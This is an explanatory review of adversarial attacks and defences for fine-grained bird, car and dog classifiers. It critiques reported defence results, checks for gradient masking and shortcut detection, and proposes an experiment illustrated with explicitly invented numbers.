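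Four photographs of one species are limited evidence for a diagnosis. The maps are more informative than most heatmaps because these networks compute their class scores from them. But each position on the map depends on a much larger area of the photograph, so a high value at the beak may partly reflect other parts of the image. The water prototypes show that an attacker can exploit the background, but they do not show that the network needed water to recognise the bird before the attack.

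### A defence that separates the classes

The defence by Nakka and Salzmann addresses both supposed causes. During training, it pulls the features of important regions towards prototypes of the correct class and pushes them away from those of other classes. For a single image, the added loss is

loss = Σ aₜ · (λ₁ · dₜ² − λ₂ · eₜ²)

where aₜ is the attention given to region t, dₜ is the distance from its features to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and eₜ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the pull and the push. To discount the background, the network also multiplies each region's similarity to a prototype by its attention, so regions with low attention have little influence on the answer.

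The defence was tested on CUB and Stanford Cars, with every photograph cropped to a box around the bird or car. The next table shows the accuracy of networks built on VGG-16 before and after ten-step PGD attacks.

| Network | Birds: unattacked (%) | 2/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | Cars: unattacked (%) | 2/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional pooling | 78.0 | 23.5 | 11.7 | 91.2 | 28.8 | 6.9 |
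| Attentional pooling, with defence | 80.4 | 35.3 | 21.8 | 88.5 | 46.5 | 21.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 69.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| ProtoPNet, with defence | 73.2 | 38.4 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 47.8 | 32.9 |

Undefended car classifiers are very fragile. Changes of at most two brightness steps cut the better one's accuracy from 91% to 29%. The defence helped in every case and had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images, raising it for birds and lowering it slightly for cars.

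The researchers also tested parts of the defence separately, on birds at 8/255. Adding attention to ProtoPNet, without the new loss, raised its accuracy from 0% to 13.8%. Adding the pull towards the correct class raised it to 18.7%, and then adding the push away from other classes raised it to 30.1%. With the push but not the pull, accuracy was 0%. These results suggest that discounting the background and separating the classes both help. However, attention also changes how the network weights the parts of the bird, so the first gain cannot be attributed to discounting the background alone.

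A defence that moves classes apart in a network's features makes them harder to confuse only if it increases the distances between classes by more than it increases the features' sensitivity to pixel changes. Doubling every feature, for example, would double both. Only attacks on the pixels can show whether a defence meets this condition.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

Some defences merely make the gradient less useful to an attacker, an effect called gradient masking. PGD then fails to find harmful changes that exist. One way to detect this is to create adversarial images using a different network and test them on the defended one. An attacker with full access could also use these images, so if they do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack has missed changes that work.

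Nakka and Salzmann ran this test and concluded that gradient masking was not a problem, because transferred attacks succeeded less often than direct ones. Their figures for VGG-16 on birds contradict this. The transferred images in the next table come from another network built on VGG-16.

| Network | Accuracy under direct attack at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy on transferred images (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
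|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional pooling | 11.7 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Attentional pooling, with defence | 21.8 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Attentional pooling, adversarially trained | 16.9 | 54.6 | 16.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| ProtoPNet, with defence | 30.1 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The last column is the better estimate, though a stronger attack could lower any of its figures. By this measure, the defence improves the attentional pooling network by about 3 points instead of 10. The paper highlights that this network does better with the defence than with adversarial training, at 21.8% against 16.9%. With the lower figures, adversarial training does better, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unattacked birds, to 54.9%.

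More of the gain remains on cars, where the lower figure for the attentional pooling network is 6.9% without the defence and 19.9% with it. More of the gain also remains with the larger VGG-19, perhaps because images made with VGG-16 transfer less well to it. The ResNet-34 results contain another warning sign. When the attack budget quadrupled from 2/255 to 8/255, the accuracy of the defended ProtoPNet on birds fell only from 14.2% to 13.0%, so the attack may have stopped making progress.

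None of these attacks took more than ten steps, so the defence still needs testing against longer attacks and attacks designed against it. Shafiee and Elhamifar (2022) cite the defence in *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models* as evidence that separating classes improves robustness, but they attacked other models.

### Perturbations built from attributes

Shafiee and Elhamifar studied universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that can fool a network on many images. They learned one pattern for each attribute, such as a red wing, and combined these into a pattern for each species, instead of using the usual single pattern for all classes. The models they attacked recognise classes from lists of attributes, including classes with no training photographs.

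On CUB, when the overall size of the change was limited, the combined patterns fooled a model called DAZLE on 96% of the photographs of training-set species that it had classified correctly. Two ordinary universal attacks fooled it on 35% and 27%. The gap was much smaller when the limit applied to each pixel separately, with the combined patterns at 98% and the better ordinary attack at 89%.

The patterns for red bills, wings and breasts contributed most to the attack, while those for pointed tails, which many species have, contributed little. The network labeled many gray catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants as "painted bunting", a species with a red breast. These birds look very different from a painted bunting, so similarity between species cannot explain every successful attack, at least with perturbations of this size. However, the attributes' names come from the species descriptions,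 so we cannot conclude from the name "red breast" that the pattern makes the network detect red.

The combined patterns fooled all four models more often on CUB, a bird dataset, than on a dataset of 50 animals such as pandas and zebras. For one model, the rates were 70% and 8%. This fits the explanation that fine-grained classes are easier to attack because they are close together, but CUB also has more classes and more than three times as many attributes for the attack to use.

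### Finding shortcuts with a BagNet

*Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to find shortcuts in a network without access to its weights. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a street scene contains a car, then treated it as a black box, observing only its outputs. They also trained a BagNet, which scores small squares of an image independently, on the same task.

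The BagNet's scores show which squares it counts as evidence for a car. The researchers selected squares that scored in the top 1% but contained no part of a car, according to a hand-labelled map of the scene. These showed things such as rubbish bins, kerbs and buildings. They copied each square to 198 positions in the photograph it came from, one at a time, and recorded how often the ResNet-50 changed its answer from "no car" to "car".

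| Square pasted into the photograph | Average number of positions that changed the answer (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut found by the BagNet | 20.6 |
| Random square without a car | 11.9 |
| Shortcut replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Shortcut with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The last two rows show that pasting alone has some effect, because it creates artificial edges. The shortcuts found by the BagNet had a considerably larger effect, so the two networks must have learned some of the same false evidence. However, random squares changed the answer more than half as often as the shortcuts did, and the shortcuts changed it at only about a tenth of the positions, mostly in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually appear.

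These squares are visible and come from real photographs, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Their success shows that the ResNet-50 uses shortcuts, but it does not show that these shortcuts make the model vulnerable to invisible changes.

The method could also be used on a classifier of car models. Researchers would use a BagNet to find squares outside the car that favour one car model, such as part of a dealer's sign, and paste them into photographs of other models. The method would miss shortcuts too large to fit in a small square, and any that only one of the two networks had learned.

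### Results on newer models

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, attacked four image encoders with PGD and measured how well the encoders' features still separated the classes. They tested on CUB and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 everyday classes.

| Image encoder | CUB: before → after (%) | Share kept (%) | CIFAR-100: before → after (%) | Share kept (%) |
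|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 89.0 → 24.9 | 28 | 93.1 → 50.8 | 55 |
| CoCa | 79.9 → 23.4 | 29 | 86.9 → 52.2 | 60 |
| DINOv2 | 91.6 → 25.9 | 28 | 93.4 → 42.4 | 45 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 88.8 → 73.9 | 83 | 89.8 → 72.2 | 80 |

The first three encoders lost much more accuracy on birds than on everyday classes, as the closeness explanation predicts. The fourth lost about the same on both, even though it classified the same birds, so the similarity of the species cannot by itself determine how fragile a classifier is. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on carefully labelled images made the fourth encoder's features more robust. But ordinary networks rarely withstand attacks this well, so a stronger attack aimed directly at the class scores would be a useful check on this result.

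The comparison between datasets also has a weakness, because the photographs in CIFAR-100 are tiny and less detailed than those in CUB. The same problem affects *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019), which reports that attacks reduced accuracy more on birds than on broader animal classes. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) reports that adversarial training also restored more accuracy on birds. The similarity between species therefore does not entirely determine how fragile bird classifiers are, though these classifiers also had more accuracy to regain.

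Yu and colleagues also made visible changes to photographs of dogs and asked two vision-language models to choose the breed from a list. Turning the background grey reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.6 for InternVL3, while changing the dog's colour reduced it by 6.6 and 9.2. The models therefore seem to rely too little on background for it to explain much of their fragility on dogs, although background may matter more for cars.

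Misleading text reduced accuracy more than any of these visual changes. When a prompt about a bird suggested the wrong species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, even though the image was unchanged.

### How to separate the two explanations

A better experiment would use the same car photographs and the same network for both fine and coarse labels. The network would predict the car model, and researchers would score each prediction by exact model and by body type, such as sedan or pickup. For each photograph, they would find the smallest change that makes the network predict a different model, and the smallest change that makes it predict a model with a different body type.

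The smallest change that alters the predicted car model can never be larger than the smallest change that alters the predicted body type, because a change in prediction from a sedan to a pickup is also a change of model. A gap between the two therefore doesn't show that similarity between cars matters. To test whether it does, researchers can sort the car models into random groups of the same sizes as the body types, so that the models most similar to a given sedan mostly fall into other groups. If moving a car into another random group takes a much smaller change than moving it into another body type, similarity matters, since the number of groups is the same in both cases and cannot explain the difference.

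To test for shortcuts, researchers would train more networks of the same design on three sets of edited photographs. They would shuffle the backgrounds in the first set so that a background no longer predicts the car model, smooth away surface patterns in the second, and do both in the third. Editing only the test photographs would not be enough, because a network that had learned to rely on forecourts in the background would still respond to them, and an attacker could fool it with a faint imitation of one.

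The next table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts. Each value is the smallest change per pixel with which an attack succeeds, in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range.

| Training photographs (invented numbers) | If closeness is the cause: new model | New body type | If shortcuts are the cause: new model | New body type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
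| Backgrounds shuffled | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Surface patterns smoothed | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Both edits | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If closeness is the cause, the edits barely help, and smoothing may even make the network easier to attack by removing useful details such as the grille pattern. If shortcuts are the cause, the edits make the exact-model label much harder to change, and the gap between the two kinds of label shrinks. The networks should have similar accuracy on unattacked photographs, and the attacks should include long runs and adversarial images made using other networks, so that gradient masking is not mistaken for robustness.

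The two causes could also work together. When two car models have almost the same bodywork, the background may be the easiest way to tell them apart, so their similarity would encourage the classifier to rely on a shortcut. In that case, shuffling the backgrounds should help most with the pairs of car models that look most alike.
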